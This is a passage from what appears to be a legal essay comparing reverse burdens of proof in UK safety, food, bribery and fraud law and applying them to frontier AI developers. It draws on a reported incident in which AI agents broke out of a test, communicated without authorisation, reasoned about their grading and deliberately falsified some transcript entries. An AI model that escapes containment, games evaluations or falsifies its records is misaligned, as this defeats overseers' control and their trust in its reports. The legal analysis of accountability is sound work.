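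According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said a fuller investigation would need outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This could take weeks or months. Section 20 would give a British inspector some of these powers. In the United States, the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

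Hodivala's reply to the knowledge argument can therefore be made here too, but acting on it would cost much more. The METR team estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the breach. A regulator could hire experts and buy computing power, but if it could analyse the evidence only with the defendant's product, the defendant would still have the advantage in expertise that Tuckey described.

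### What OpenAI could have done

Some of the precautions OpenAI left out need no special knowledge of AI. Isolation, strong authentication and giving each user as little access as possible are standard security measures, and OpenAI's technical report says they are as important as ever. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, an outside security company, to check its findings and help identify improvements, so other people have the expertise to say whether it could have isolated the test more securely. An expert witness could give that evidence for either side, much as an engineer could about the saw.

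Other precautions depend on why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in training the company had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways it had not intended. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI should have detected and stopped this earlier. To judge that, a jury would need to know how often the behaviour occurred in training, how many false alarms a better detector would have raised, and whether a model trained differently would have kept to its task. Only the developer can answer the first question from its records. It would have to run experiments to answer the other two, and outsiders could not run them without the model.

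The knowledge argument is thus stronger for AI training than for most workplaces to which courts have applied it. An inspector with a tape measure could have established most of the facts in *EGS*, where the gate crushed the boy. But the argument assumes that the developer knows the relevant facts about its own systems.

### What developers do not know

OpenAI often explains the breach in cautious terms. It believes the unauthorised communication began because models trained to work in teams applied the habit elsewhere, and it says that rewarding the unintended behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened. It reached these views after reviewing millions of records from past training and testing, using monitoring tools it had improved in response to the incident.

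OpenAI already had some of the facts. The test contained 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach, and OpenAI now thinks that agents given tasks that seemed impossible were much more likely to go out of bounds. The company could have counted the unsolved tasks before July, but it had not connected them with this danger.

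Advance tests may also mislead. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises the computer systems around it during this kind of test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI offers this as reassurance about its products, and may be right, but the result also shows that tests in one set-up can be a very poor guide to behaviour in another. A developer that relied on tests of the finished product to prove that its research models needed no further safeguards would have been badly wrong.

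The models also reasoned about how OpenAI would grade them, and many carried on because they misunderstood the grading system. A model that reasons about how it is graded might behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test, though OpenAI's account does not establish that these models did so. METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The false entries were small and easy to spot, but a company's records are its main evidence of what it did, and courts have not had to deal with records that the machinery itself could alter.

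### Who should bear the ignorance

Suppose a £4 million monitoring system might have prevented an accident that caused £50 million of harm. One expert thinks the system would have cut the chance of the accident by 20 percentage points, which makes it worth £10 million. Another thinks it would have cut the chance by one percentage point, which makes it worth £500,000, an eighth of its cost. If the jurors cannot choose between the experts, the developer is acquitted when the prosecution has the burden of proof, but convicted when section 40 puts that burden on the developer. Such disputes are likely whenever nobody understands a model well enough to predict its behaviour.

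The test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* uses the best assessment that anyone could have made before the accident. The developer therefore has to prove that a careful assessor at the time would reasonably have left the system out, not which expert was right. But a careful assessor who thought the two estimates equally likely would have valued the system at the average of £10 million and £500,000, or £5.25 million, and bought it. Uncertainty about how well a precaution works can be a reason to take it, especially when the possible harm is large.

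Whether it is fair to make the developer bear the remaining doubt depends on whether it could have removed that doubt. In July 2026 the leaders of OpenAI's response could have learned about the message board from colleagues. A developer can also run more experiments, or postpone a risky test until it has run them. Hugging Face could do none of this. The developer can find out more easily than any other party involved, and it chose to go ahead without knowing.

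This reasoning fails when nobody could have found out. If the best researchers in the field had no method of predicting some behaviour, the developer's failure to prove what would have prevented it is no evidence of whether it took care. The European Court of Human Rights has objected to an "unattainable burden of proof", and a developer in this position would have a good case that it faced one. The hard part would be persuading the jury that nobody could have predicted the behaviour, since the developer would have to prove that too. OpenAI calls the breach "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but a prosecutor would reply that in May OpenAI's own staff had seen two of the contributing factors, the message board and the forbidden internet access.

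### Whether the rule rewards looking

A reverse burden gives a company a reason to investigate its own risks, because it will need evidence for its defence. But investigation also creates evidence for the prosecution, as the airport's fault reports did. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the danger has already caused visible harm, since the prosecution must prove a real risk before section 40 applies.

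| | After a serious accident | Before any accident |
|---|---|---|
| The developer looked for problems | It has evidence for its defence, but its files may contain a warning that it ignored | Its own test results may be the prosecutor's only proof of a risk |
| The developer did not look | It has little with which to prove that nothing more was practicable | The prosecutor may be unable to prove a risk at all |

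After an accident, section 40 favours a developer that had looked for problems. A company that kept no records would be as badly placed as the National Coal Board was in *Edwards*. If the prosecution had to prove everything, the same company might benefit from its ignorance. Section 40 is therefore better than the ordinary rule at encouraging companies to look for problems that are likely to come to light.

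Before an accident, however, a developer can have an incentive not to test its model. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but the developer's tests may be the only way to learn that an unreleased model is dangerous. A developer that expects nothing to go wrong, or expects that nobody could trace the harm to its model, is better off not running them. The reverse burden cannot correct this, because it applies only in a prosecution and none is brought.

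A criminal offence would also make developers more cautious about what they publish after an accident. OpenAI published its timeline and let outsiders read its transcripts, and a prosecutor could quote both. The METR investigators write that they were already conscious, while drafting, that harsh findings might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. Under a reverse burden, though, a developer would at least have to produce its evidence in court if it wanted to be acquitted.

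Parliament could deal with the bottom-right cell of the table by making it a separate offence to fail to run specified tests or keep the results. The prosecutor could then prove that the results were missing without knowing anything about the model.

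## The objection that people may be convicted despite a reasonable doubt

Even when a company chose its trade freely and holds all the evidence, a jury may be unsure whether it did anything wrong. Section 40 can require the jurors to convict in that case if they are sure about the danger. Critics think easier enforcement does not justify this.

Reginald Woolmington's two murder trials suggest how much the burden of proof can matter. According to *‘Well, the burden never shifts, but it does’* (Crosby, 2022), the first judge told the jurors to acquit if they had a reasonable doubt that the shooting was deliberate, and after 65 minutes they could not agree. The second jury convicted him after a direction that the House of Lords later rejected, which did not require the jurors to be sure that the shooting was deliberate. The burden was not the only difference, because the prosecution had by then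 obtained expert evidence that the gun was unlikely to have gone off by accident.

A conviction under section 2 or 3 of the 1974 Act is a public judgment that the defendant wrongly put people in danger, and an individual employer can go to prison for it. Yet jurors can convict while thinking it quite possible that the defendant did everything it should have. In *R v Whyte* (1988), which Glover quotes, Canada's Chief Justice Dickson said that a law breaches the presumption of innocence if an accused who fails to prove a point can be convicted "in spite of a reasonable doubt" about guilt.

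The Australian Law Reform Commission's *A common law principle* quotes William Blackstone's 1765 maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that maxim, courts should acquit everyone in the illustration of 100 trials, where about 30 defendants were innocent.

Jamas Hodivala QC, for the nursing home company in *AH Ltd*, told the Court of Appeal that "allowing the innocent to go free does not undermine the regulatory regime". That is true, but the rule he wanted would also let some guilty companies go free, and he needed to show that this would do little harm.

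### Whether practicability belongs to the offence

Supporters of section 40 can reply that the prosecution must first prove the offence, and that the defendant is then establishing an excuse rather than proving its innocence. This reply depends on a distinction between an offence and its exceptions, which Glover describes as a matter of academic dispute. Glanville Williams, a leading scholar of English criminal law, thought the distinction was often "purely verbal, a matter of convenience in expression".

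Kenneth Campbell replied in 1987 that the line between offences and defences marks a real difference in reasons. On his account, an offence describes conduct that there is some legal reason against, though the reason may not be conclusive, and a defence describes conditions that excuse the conduct. He gave the example of two people's views on abortion. One thinks abortion is wrong in general but would excuse a doctor who performs one on medical grounds. The other sees nothing wrong with abortion unless it is done without a doctor or without medical grounds. They would permit the same abortions but disagree about whether those abortions need an excuse.

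On Williams's view, calling practicability a defence does not answer the objection to section 40. If the joinery firm could not reasonably have guarded its saw, it is innocent and convicting it is unjust, however Parliament worded the statute.

Campbell's view depends on what Parliament thought was wrong. If exposing a worker to a real danger is wrong unless the employer can justify it, section 40 only makes the employer prove its justification. If the wrong is failing to take a reasonable precaution, section 40 makes the employer disprove the wrong itself. The second reading seems better, though the first has some appeal because an injured worker can fairly expect an explanation from his employer. Much useful work is dangerous even when it is managed well. A roofer can fall from good scaffolding, and it would be odd to say that every roofing firm commits a wrong each day and has to justify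 it. The second reading also fits the ruling in *HTM* that "so far as is reasonably practicable" qualifies the duty.

Glover reports that Julius Stone, who devised the gorilla example, accepted that "an authoritative form of words" could keep an offence and an exception apart. The wording of the 1974 Act can be read either way, because sections 2 and 3 put the qualification inside the duty, while section 40 treats it as an exception for the purposes of proof.

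### The Hong Kong case

Hodivala relied on this in *AH Ltd*, citing *Attorney General of Hong Kong v Lee Kwong-Kut* (1993), a decision of the Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Hong Kong. The offence was having property that someone could reasonably suspect was stolen, and failing to give a satisfactory account of it. Hong Kong's Attorney General argued that a satisfactory account was a "special defence". Lord Woolf held that failing to give one was an element of the offence, and that making the accused prove they had given one was incompatible with the presumption of innocence.

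Under his test, as the Court of Appeal quotes it, a court considers whether the prosecution has to prove "the important elements of the offence", leaving the defendant to establish something like a proviso or exemption. He also wanted courts to look at the substance of an offence rather than the form of its drafting, according to a passage in vLex's *Attorney General of Hong Kong v Lee Kwong-kut*, a collection of later citations. In a drugs case from the late 1990s, published in the Gibraltar Law Reports, the court followed him and struck down a statute that made a person caught with drugs disprove an intention to supply them, because that intention was the most serious element.

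Under section 40 the prosecution must prove a real danger. Lee's prosecutors had to prove less, since a man carrying suspicious goods may be harming nobody. But the roofer's case suggests that danger alone does not make an employer guilty. The important element is the missing precaution, and section 40 makes the defendant disprove it. Hodivala complained that Lord Justice Tuckey did none of this analysis in *Davies*, and from the passages quoted in *AH Ltd* the complaint looks fair.

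*Lee Kwong-Kut* does not settle the matter in his favour, though. Lord Woolf refused to lay down rigid standards and accepted that some exceptions are justifiable. He also warned that if courts were too strict about statutory defences, legislatures might stop including them, which would leave the accused worse off. The Court of Appeal did not have to consider these points because it held that *Chargot* bound it.

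### What the critics would change

Lord Woolf's warning resembles one of the dangers described in *Four Threats to the Presumption of Innocence* (Ashworth, 2006). Legislatures can define offences so that the presumption has less effect, courts can recognise more exceptions to it, and governments can replace prosecutions with civil or hybrid procedures. Section 40 is such an exception, but abolishing it could lead Parliament to redefine the offences or to use civil or hybrid procedures instead of prosecutions.

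Allen's Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Reconciling Reverse Burdens of Proof with the Presumption of Innocence* (2021), offers the most thorough remedy. Allen argues that the presumption of innocence forbids the state from making the accused bear the risk of failing to persuade the jury about any fact that bears on guilt. He would allow a reverse burden only for "non-exculpatory" defences, such as diplomatic immunity, which have nothing to do with whether the accused did wrong. He rejects the courts' practice of asking whether each burden is proportionate, so on his approach the reasons given in *Davies* could not save section 40. He wants legislatures to draft offences with the burden of proof in mind, and considers whether this would lead to more strict liability.

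By contrast, Federico Picinali's article *Innocence and burdens of proof in English criminal law* defends a purely procedural reading of the presumption of innocence, on which it has no influence over what counts as a crime. This reading leaves Parliament free to make employers liable for every real danger. But it doesn't obviously favour section 40, because Parliament chose to make practicability part of the duty.

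In 2005, Ian Dennis criticised the idea that people accept a reverse burden along with the risks of their business. Oxford University Press's *Outline answers to essay questions* summarises his argument that this idea fits poorly with the common law defences to serious crimes, where the defendant has only an evidential burden. An employer accused of leaving a saw unguarded has a heavier burden than someone who kills and pleads self-defence. The same summary suggests taking regulatory offences out of the criminal law and keeping the presumption of innocence for the crimes that remain.

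The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010) proposed something close to that. The Commission provisionally wanted to keep criminal law for people who deserve the stigma of conviction because they have done something seriously reprehensible, and not to use it as the main way of promoting regulatory aims (according to the blog Corporate Law and Governance, 2010). Jeremy Horder, the commissioner in charge, said that civil penalties were quicker and cheaper but "not a soft option", since civil fines can exceed what courts impose (quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Scrap low-level criminal offences in regulatory fields, says Law Commission*, 2010).

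This creates some difficulty for defenders of section 40. If breaking sections 2 and 3 deserves the stigma of a crime, the prosecution should have to prove whatever makes it deserve that stigma, and if it doesn't, a civil penalty would be enough. The table shows how the joinery firm would fare under each rule, assuming everyone accepts that the saw was dangerous.

| Rule | A guard was probably not practicable | The evidence is evenly balanced | A guard was probably practicable, but there is a reasonable doubt |
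|---|---|---|---|
| Section 40 | Acquitted | Convicted | Convicted |
| Evidential burden on the firm | Acquitted | Acquitted | Acquitted |
| Civil penalty, with the regulator proving its case on the balance of probabilities | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Absolute duty with no defence | Convicted | Convicted | Convicted |

On whether a firm did all that was reasonably practicable, a civil penalty would lead to the same result as section 40 unless the evidence was evenly balanced, and nobody would be convicted. But the regulator would have to prove the danger only on the balance of probabilities, so firms would lose some of the protection that saved the headmaster in *Porter*. Ashworth criticised the move to civil procedures because of this kind of loss.

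Other critics objected to the Law Commission's paper because they wanted more corporate convictions. Tombs and Whyte (2011), in *Corporate or criminal?*, warned of the dangers of reducing prosecutions and thought the paper would disappoint anyone who hoped the law would start holding companies to account. In 2024, fourteen years after the consultation, the Law Commission still listed the project as being at the response analysis stage.

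### What defenders say

The objection is weaker for companies, because they cannot go to prison. The presumption of innocence exists partly because the state can lock people up, and a fine on a large company affects no one's life nearly as much. But that reasoning does not apply to an individual employer like Davies.

Defenders also point out that the prosecution has to prove the danger before the defendant has to prove anything. How far this answers the objection depends on whether exposing people to danger is wrong in itself, the question discussed above in relation to Campbell. The argument is more convincing when a well-run business would not have had the danger at all, such as an open trap door, than when the danger is inherent in the work.

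A subtler reply is that a doubt about precautions is less serious than a doubt about harm. If jurors are sure that a saw injured a worker and that the firm had left it unguarded, their only doubt is whether a guard was worth its cost. Convicting a firm that had done just enough seems much less terrible than convicting the wrong man of murder.

That is true of some doubts about practicability. Jurors who accept that a guard cost eight times the value of the risk it would remove may still disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate, and convicting a firm so close to the line is hardly a great injustice. But the doubt may also be factual, such as whether anyone sold a guard that fitted the saw. And in other fields, the criminal law gives the accused the benefit of doubts about standards. Even if a video shows exactly how a motorist drove, magistrates must be sure that the driving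 was careless before they convict.

None of these replies removes the objection, because each explains only why convicting an innocent company is less bad than it sounds. To justify convicting one at all, the state needs to show that it could not enforce the duty without the reverse burden.

### Enforcement in Australia without a reverse burden

Australia's model safety laws offer the closest comparison, since they use the same standard as the 1974 Act but make the prosecution prove that more was reasonably practicable. Most of the country adopted them in 2012 and 2013, though Victoria had not by March 2026. In *WorkCover Authority of NSW v Eastern Basin* (2015), a New South Wales judge said the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the work created a risk, that the measure named in the charge would have removed or reduced it, and that taking the measure was reasonably practicable.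 The defendant therefore knows in advance which precaution it is accused of failing to take, as the defence lawyers wanted in *Chargot*.

Only Queensland and New South Wales had reversed the burden before then, according to the Queensland Government's *Best Practice Review of Workplace Health and Safety Queensland* (2017). Both states imposed absolute duties, with reasonable care or practicability as a defence. The national review that designed the model laws moved practicability into the duty, and concluded that the burden should therefore move to the prosecution. So in Australia, the distinction that Williams thought merely verbal determined who had to prove practicability. The British Parliament had also put practicability in the duty, but left the burden on the defendant.

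Queensland's later experience appears to support section 40. The Queensland Government (2018) reported that prosecutions fell from 98 in 2011–12 to 67 in 2016–17. It said there might be several reasons but thought the new burden had "had a direct impact". The review it had commissioned found a "not-insignificant case" for returning to the old rule, and asked for a national inquiry to examine the effects on prosecutions and safety.

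The evidence is weaker than it looks. Queensland changed the duty, the categories of offence and the sanctions at the same time as the burden, so the fall of about 32% cannot be put down to any one of them. HSE's prosecutions in Britain fell by almost exactly the same proportion between 2018/19 and 2024/25, from 361 to 246, although section 40 did not change. Even after its fall, Queensland brought more than twice as many prosecutions per head as HSE did in 2018/19, based on 2017 populations of about 5 million in Queensland and 65 million in Great Britain. This comparison is rough, because British councils also prosecute and the two regulators may count cases differently.

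The ACTU (2018), the national trade union body, made a stronger claim with less support. It told the national review that the prosecution's burden was "unreasonably onerous" and had "predictably" made it harder for cases to succeed. The footnote to that claim reads only "Stats on reduced prosecutions" and gives no figures. Elsewhere the ACTU says that legal proceedings had declined steadily over ten years, so the decline began well before the burden changed. It also reports that every prosecution brought by a union in New South Wales under the old law succeeded. The unions may have chosen their cases carefully, or defendants may have had very little chance.

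Some of the difficulty in Australia is unrelated to practicability. There have been very few convictions for the most serious category of offence, which AICD's *Review into model work health and safety laws* attributes to the need to prove recklessness. More recently, unions told Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026) that regulators prosecute too rarely, partly because they are reluctant to bring cases against government bodies.

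Australia's experience therefore casts doubt on Tuckey's fear that prosecutors could not manage without the rule, at least for ordinary accidents. It does not show that the rule makes no difference, because nobody has published a comparison of safety or conviction rates that separates the effect of the burden from that of the other changes. One Australian regulator told Safe Work Australia that prosecuting a company before anyone is hurt deters others, but that the evidence is hard to gather. Section 40 would solve only part of that problem, since the prosecution would still have to prove the risk.

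## Due diligence and failure-to-prevent defences compared

Legislatures have options besides section 40 and Australia's model laws. Under several other British statutes, a business must prove that it was careful, either by proving diligence or by proving that it had suitable procedures, depending on the statute. Proving either can be easier than proving that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

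### Due diligence in food and consumer law

Section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* gives a defence to anyone who can "prove that he took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence. The precautions must also cover people under the defendant's control. The food journalist Chris Lyddon traces the defence to public outcry over listeria in cheese, salmonella in eggs and botulism in yoghurt. According to The Caterer's *Due diligence*, the main food offences do not require proof of intent, and Parliament included the defence to make the law fairer.

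The Food Safety Act 1990, as Parliament passed it, made the due diligence defence easier for shops that neither prepared nor imported the food. A shop selling another company's brand could succeed by proving that the fault lay with someone outside its control, and that it did not know of the offence and could not reasonably have been expected to. A shop selling its own brand also had to prove that it had made reasonable checks or had reasonably relied on its supplier's checks. A defendant who blames someone else must normally notify the prosecutor at least seven clear days before the hearing. Under section 20 of the Act, a court can convict the person who was at fault.

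Consumer law had used the same formula since the Trade Descriptions Act 1968. Newer legislation has replaced most of that Act but kept a similar defence. In *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd*, a judge found "precisely the same terms" in the law against selling knives to children. The leading case on the formula's meaning concerned a packet of washing powder.

In September 1969 a poster in the window of Tesco's shop in Northwich offered giant packets of Radiant for 2s 11d. The reduced packets had sold out the evening before. An assistant refilled the shelf with ordinary packets at 3s 11d and did not tell the manager, Mr Clement. He wrote "All special offers O.K." in the daily record without checking the shelf. A pensioner paid the full price and complained to an inspector, and the magistrates fined Tesco £25.

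In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords overturned Tesco's conviction. To use the defence, Tesco had to prove that the offence was due to a cause such as the default of "another person", and that it had itself taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Lord Reid, who had dissented in *Nimmo* four years earlier, said that a company normally acts through its board, its managing director and perhaps other senior officers. A shop manager who takes orders from above is not the company, so Clement was "another person" and his carelessness did not count as Tesco's.

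Tesco still had to prove its own diligence, and it had good evidence. Clement had attended a six-day management course and a half-day course on the 1968 Act. An inspector responsible for only six to eight shops visited him weekly, and an area controller and a regional director supervised the inspector. The prosecutor argued that convicting companies in such cases would make them try harder. Reid replied, "if he has done all he can how can he do more?" He added that "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it" would not be due diligence.

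Some MPs disliked the result. Hansard (1971) records Mr Fletcher-Cooke complaining that nobody had expected a large company to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers". Another MP, J. T. Price, warned that if the same principle applied to the Factories Act, the main culprits might escape altogether. The minister, Mr Ridley, saw no reason to change the law.

### Why employers could not use Tesco's argument

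Price's fear did not come true for the duties in sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act. In *R v British Steel plc*, two subcontracted workers were moving a steel tower under the company's supervision when a platform fell and killed one of them. According to the case summary *Regina v British Steel Plc*, the company claimed that it had delegated its responsibilities. The Court of Appeal held in December 1994 that a company has no defence merely because its "directing mind" took reasonable care to delegate to a competent person. The prosecution therefore does not have to prove that senior management contributed to the offence, as LCCSA's *R v British Steel Plc* (1994) explains.

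The difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 24 of the 1968 Act excused a defendant if "he" took all reasonable precautions, so the Lords had to decide who "he" was when the defendant was a company. Section 3 of the 1974 Act requires an employer to run its whole business safely so far as is reasonably practicable, and the business includes the work of supervisors and shop managers. For the same reason, head office's ignorance did not excuse the supermarket company in *Gateway*.

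Employers have also tried blaming contractors. In June 1990 a specialist contractor was repairing the lining of a tank at Associated Octel's chemical plant in Ellesmere Port. One of the contractor's employees, Mr Cuthbert, was cleaning the lining with acetone that he kept in an old paint bucket. His light bulb broke and ignited the vapour, and he was badly burned. Octel argued that it had no right to control how an independent contractor worked.

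The Independent's *Employer guilty over injury to contractor* (1996) reports Lord Hoffmann's ruling in the House of Lords that section 3 imposes a duty on the employer itself, rather than making it liable for a contractor's wrongs. If the contractor's work is part of the employer's business, the employer must insist on whatever conditions are needed and reasonably practicable. Whether the work is part of the business is a question of fact for the jury. The trial judge had not left it to them, but the Lords upheld the conviction because no properly directed jury could have found that the contractor's tank repair was not part of running the plant.

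Octel also had a system, which required contractors to fill in a form for every job and Octel's engineers to authorise it after considering the precautions. The prosecution called evidence that the engineers did this perfunctorily. Octel had given Cuthbert protective clothing and a mask, but no special air lamp, closed container or forced ventilation. On those facts a due diligence defence might well have failed too, because Lord Reid had excluded paper schemes from it.

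The two tests are also closer than *Tesco* and *British Steel* suggest. In *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998), a gas-fitting company faced charges under section 3 and under gas safety regulations after one of its fitters left a gas pipe unsealed. The regulations excused an employer that had taken "all reasonable steps". The trial judge told the jurors that for section 3 "All reasonable care is not enough", because the company had to do everything reasonably practicable. He also told them that the two defences were very similar, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

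The trial judge was wrong, however, to let the jurors count the fitter's own mistake against the company when they considered the "all reasonable steps" defence, because an employer could then never use the defence. The court similarly held that, under section 3, an employee's carelessness does not by itself prevent an employer from proving that it did everything reasonably practicable. A well-run company can therefore still have a defence under either test when a junior employee makes an isolated mistake. The tests differ most when a manager or supervisor was at fault, as Clement was.

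### Both tests in the fire safety rules

The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005, which covers most non-domestic premises in England and Wales, uses both tests. Article 34 copies section 40 almost word for word, leaving out only the reference to "best practicable means". Article 34 applies to the duty in article 8 to ensure employees' safety so far as is reasonably practicable. For everyone else, article 8 requires such precautions "as may reasonably be required in the circumstances of the case". Article 33 provides a due diligence defence, except for breaches of the duty to employees.

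Suppose a hotel locks a fire exit on a corridor used by a porter and a guest. The prosecutor must first prove that the locked exit put someone at risk of death or serious injury. On a charge of failing to protect the porter, the hotel must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, and it cannot rely on due diligence. On a charge of failing to protect the guest, the prosecutor must also prove that an unlocked exit was reasonably required, and the hotel can then try to prove due diligence.

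The Order also blocks the argument that saved Tesco. Under article 32(11), an employer has no defence "by reason of any act or default" of an employee, and the due diligence defence is expressly subject to that rule. The hotel could not avoid liability by proving that its duty manager had locked the door against instructions. A legislature can therefore adopt a due diligence defence without accepting the result in *Tesco*.

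### Adequate procedures and the Skansen trial

Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, headed *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, a business commits an offence if a person associated with it bribes someone to win business or an advantage for it. The business has a defence if it can prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such conduct. The Ministry of Justice's guidance, *The Bribery Act 2010*, explains that the defence can succeed "despite a particular case of bribery", so a bribe does not in itself prove that the procedures were inadequate.

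Skansen Interiors, an office refitter with about 30 staff, was the first company to contest the charge before a jury, and it lost. In 2013 its managing director bribed a project manager at a property company to win two contracts worth £6 million. Skansen paid £10,000 through a separate company that had done no work for it, and its management board approved the invoices, according to Freeths' *Inadequacy of adequate procedures under Bribery Act* (2018). In early 2014 a new chief executive withheld a further £29,000 that he found suspicious. According to Travers Smith's *Bribery Update*, he investigated, introduced an anti-bribery policy, dismissed the managing director and reported the matter.

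The Crown Prosecution Service charged the company anyway, and the trial in February 2018 lasted two days (McAdams and Gregory, 2018, *Anti-corruption lessons for MedTech companies following first conviction*). Skansen argued that a small company in one open-plan office did not need elaborate rules. It pointed to its general ethics policy, its checks on invoices, and contract clauses prohibiting bribery. It also said that stopping the largest payment showed its controls worked.

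Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018) reports that Skansen had no separate anti-bribery policy at the time, no proper training and nobody responsible for compliance. Prosecutors emphasised the lack of training records and argued that the later policy was an admission that the earlier arrangements were deficient. HSE's inspector made the same argument about West Mercia Police. Skansen was dormant and had no assets, so the court could not impose a penalty.

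The verdict gives other companies little guidance. Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* points out that a jury decided the case, so there is no judgment on what counts as adequate procedures. A policy and a training session would probably not have stopped a managing director who was willing to pay bribes through another company. Under section 40, a defendant could argue that a precaution was not reasonably practicable if it would not have reduced the risk. A company defending its procedures can make a similar argument, but jurors may still count the lack of a policy against it.

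### Reasonable procedures against fraud

Parliament used the same structure for fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under section 199, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it or, in some cases, its clients. A large organisation is one that meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. Ministers can change or remove this size limit by regulations. Dechert's *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025) gives the start date as 1 September 2025 and notes that foreign organisations can also be liable if the fraud has a link to the UK.

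The organisation must prove that, when the fraud took place, it had whatever prevention procedures "it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect", or that it was not reasonable to expect any. The second alternative would have helped Skansen if the offence had been fraud and the company had been large enough to be covered. In *Howe*, by contrast, the Court of Appeal said that a company's size cannot affect the degree of care it must take for safety.

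The 2023 Act also made companies liable for a wider range of economic crimes by their senior managers, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill receives Royal Assent* (2023). Lord Reid's narrow view of who acts as the company therefore matters less for those crimes than it did in 1971.

### The defences side by side

The defendant has the legal burden in every row of this table. The prison terms apply only to individuals.

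| Law | What the prosecution proves | What the defendant proves | What the jury or magistrates judge | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 Act, sections 2, 3 and 40 | The defendant owed a duty and exposed someone to a real risk | Nothing more was reasonably practicable | Whether any further step was practicable | Fine and two years in prison |
| Fire Safety Order, duty to employees | Employees were not safe, and someone was at risk of death or serious injury | Nothing more was reasonably practicable | Whether any further step was practicable | Fine and two years in prison |
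| Fire Safety Order, duty to others | A reasonably required precaution was missing, with the same risk | All reasonable precautions and due diligence, without blaming an employee | Quality of the precautions and how well the business carried them out | Fine and two years in prison |
| Food Safety Act 1990, section 21 | The food or its sale broke the rules | All reasonable precautions and due diligence | Mainly the quality of the systems | Fine and two years in prison |
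| Trade Descriptions Act 1968, section 24 | A false or misleading description or price | The same, and that the cause was a mistake, an accident or another person | Mainly the systems that senior managers set up | Fine and two years in prison |
| Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | An associated person bribed someone to benefit the business | Adequate procedures | Quality of the systems | Unlimited fine |
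| Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, section 199 | An associated person committed fraud to benefit a large organisation or its clients | Reasonable procedures, or that none were reasonably expected | Quality of the systems | Unlimited fine |

The prosecution must prove more under the bribery and fraud offences than under section 2 or 3 of the 1974 Act, because it has to show that somebody committed a crime, not only that there was a danger.

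### Which test would be harder for an AI developer

Section 40 would be the hardest of these defences for a developer to satisfy. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's on-call staff responded to a security alert by advising that the test did not have to stop. No British offence was written for such an event, but the trial would have differed under each kind of defence.

Under the defence in *Tesco*, OpenAI could have argued that its senior managers had set up a sound system for handling alerts and that the staff who gave the advice were "another person". Under a procedures defence, it would have had to prove that its rules for reporting and escalating such alerts were adequate. Under section 40, the staff's advice would have been part of how the company ran its business, and OpenAI would have had to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to stop the test, isolate it better or take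 any other precaution.

A procedures defence is usually easier to judge afterwards, because jurors can look at dated documents and training records and ask whether somebody was responsible, as they did in two days at the Skansen trial. Under section 40, they would often have to estimate how far an untried safeguard would have reduced the chance of an accident.

However, jurors need something to compare the procedures with. Parliament required ministers to publish guidance for both the bribery and the fraud offences. The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* is only advisory, but it gives a jury a starting point. The fire safety lawyer Warren Spencer (2017), in *Laying down the law*, notes that legislation with a due diligence defence rarely specifies which precautions are enough, although safety law has many decided cases to help. AI developers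 have no such cases. Ministers would have to write guidance on containing and monitoring models while researchers still disagree about what works, and revise it often.

A procedures defence could also acquit a developer that followed every published procedure but left out a cheap safeguard its own engineers had proposed. Section 40 would make the developer explain that decision. If Parliament wanted something easier to judge than section 40, it could combine the due diligence defence with a rule like article 32(11) of the Fire Safety Order, to stop developers from escaping liability by blaming their staff, as Tesco did.

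The food rules suggest how to treat companies further down the supply chain. A start-up that sells a booking service openly built on another company's model is like a shop selling another company's brand. It could have a defence if it did not know of the fault and could not reasonably have been expected to know. If it sold the model under its own name, it would also have to prove that it had checked the model or had good reason to rely on the developer's tests.

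## How a section 40 offence would apply to a frontier AI developer

The 1974 Act may already cover part of what frontier AI developers do. Section 3 requires employers to protect people outside their workforce and is not limited to any technology. A company that trains models in London is an employer, just as a demolition firm is.

### Whether section 3 already applies

HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* sets three conditions for section 3 to apply: an employer or self-employed person, a risk to the health or safety of somebody they do not employ, and a link between that risk and the conduct of their business.

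The first condition is easy to meet, but a prosecutor has to charge the right company. A foreign developer may employ its London staff through a British subsidiary while another company in the group trains the models. The subsidiary is an employer, but the dangerous work may not be part of its business.

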